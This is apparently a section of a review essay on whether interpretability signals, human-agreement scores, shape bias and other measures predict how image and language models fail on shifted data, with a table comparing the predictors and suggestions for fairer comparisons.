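The clearest evidence on what predicts failure beyond ID accuracy comes from models with nearly the same ID accuracy. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could fit the training data perfectly by checking either that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that they are properly nested. The training data contained no strings like ")(", which pass the first check but fail the second.

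Every model was at least 99% accurate on ID strings. On strings where the rules disagree, some models almost always followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads (components that determine which earlier symbols the model draws on) whose attention on ID strings tracked the depth of nesting. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule when the rules disagreed. This held for two-layer and three-layer models separately, and the heads helped predict which rule a model followed even when its training settings were known.

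Many of these heads didn't cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues replaced all the attention patterns with uniform attention, models with one type of depth-tracking head got worse at the nesting rule, but models with another, more common type got better. The more common type indicated that a model had learned the rule, even though these heads interfered with applying it.

The theoretical case for agreement requires faithful attributions, meaning ones that reflect what the prediction depends on, but an unfaithful signal can still correlate with OOD behaviour across a set of models. The experiment also suggests caution about faithfulness tests on ID data. Removing the attention patterns lowered ID accuracy by only 0.5 points on average but had large effects on the new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). An attribution could pass or fail a removal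 test on ordinary images for reasons that don't carry over to shifted ones.

Li and colleagues studied small transformers on a parentheses task, a setting very different from reading X-rays. They also knew which two rules to look for, whereas a hospital usually can't list the rules its model might have learned.

### Shape bias and other kinds of human likeness

Models can also be compared with people on shape bias, the tendency to classify images by shape rather than texture. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the texture of elephant skin, people usually call it a cat, while many ImageNet networks call it an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that training on restyled images made a network rely more on shape and also made it more robust to many image distortions. But Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ImageNet models in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*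 (2024) and found that shape bias and similar biases were not enough to predict how well a model generalises overall.

The click-map studies showed that ordinary networks that rely on the same parts of an image as people do may be no more accurate, and may even be worse at predicting people's choices. So there is no strong reason to treat an agreement score as a measure of a general human likeness that makes a network robust.

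### Annotations, target data and ID accuracy

The table compares the predictors by what they require and by whether they improve on ID accuracy. "Target data" means data from the setting where the model will be used.

| Predictor | Human annotations | Target data | Evidence beyond ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Masks, boxes, clicks or highlights | None | Little or none for average OOD accuracy |
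| Confidence (ATC) | None | Unlabelled | Ranked models less well than ID accuracy |
| Agreement between models (ALine-D) | None | Unlabelled | Ranked models about as well as ID accuracy |
| Circuit alignment (Banerjee and colleagues) | None, but several training domains | None | Rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.73 |
| Dependency depth bias (Peng and colleagues) | None | Unlabelled | 78% of variance explained, compared with 63% |
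| Geometric markers (Chou and colleagues) | None | None | Better for new classes, worse for corrupted images |
| Causal mechanisms (Huang and colleagues) | A proposed mechanism | The prompt in question | Not comparable, since it forecasts single answers |
| Depth-tracking heads (Li and colleagues) | A proposed rule | None | Yes, among models with nearly equal ID accuracy |
| Shape bias | Labels for shape and texture | None | Not enough to predict generalisation overall |

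Most of the favourable results come from the papers that introduced the predictor, and broader tests have been less encouraging. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) reports that measures computed on training data can track generalisation without choosing better models than ordinary validation. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same measure could have a strong positive correlation with generalisation at one layer of a language model and a strong negative correlation at another. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) used results on one altered version of CIFAR-10 to pick measures for another. The chosen measures forecast the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy better than randomly chosen ones, but not consistently better than measures chosen without any shifted data.

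A predictor may do well in one experiment because of a choice of layer, threshold or measure that someone could make only after seeing the OOD results. Agreement scores have the same weakness, because they depend on the choice of attribution method and annotation. A fair comparison would fix these choices for every predictor in advance.

None of the studies described here compares agreement with internal predictors of failure. Ying and colleagues measured agreement, confidence and ID accuracy on the same models, but none of the five papers on internal predictors measured its models' agreement with people. Chou and colleagues' ImageNet networks would be a convenient place to start. Their weights are public, and ImageNet already has bounding boxes and click maps, so computing agreement would require no new annotation. This comparison would show whether selecting by agreement can yield the better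 of two sets of weights in cases where selecting by ID accuracy usually yields the worse one, although only for new classes. For shifts that keep the classes the same, one could score the models on the subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues released, after adding masks where the images lack them.
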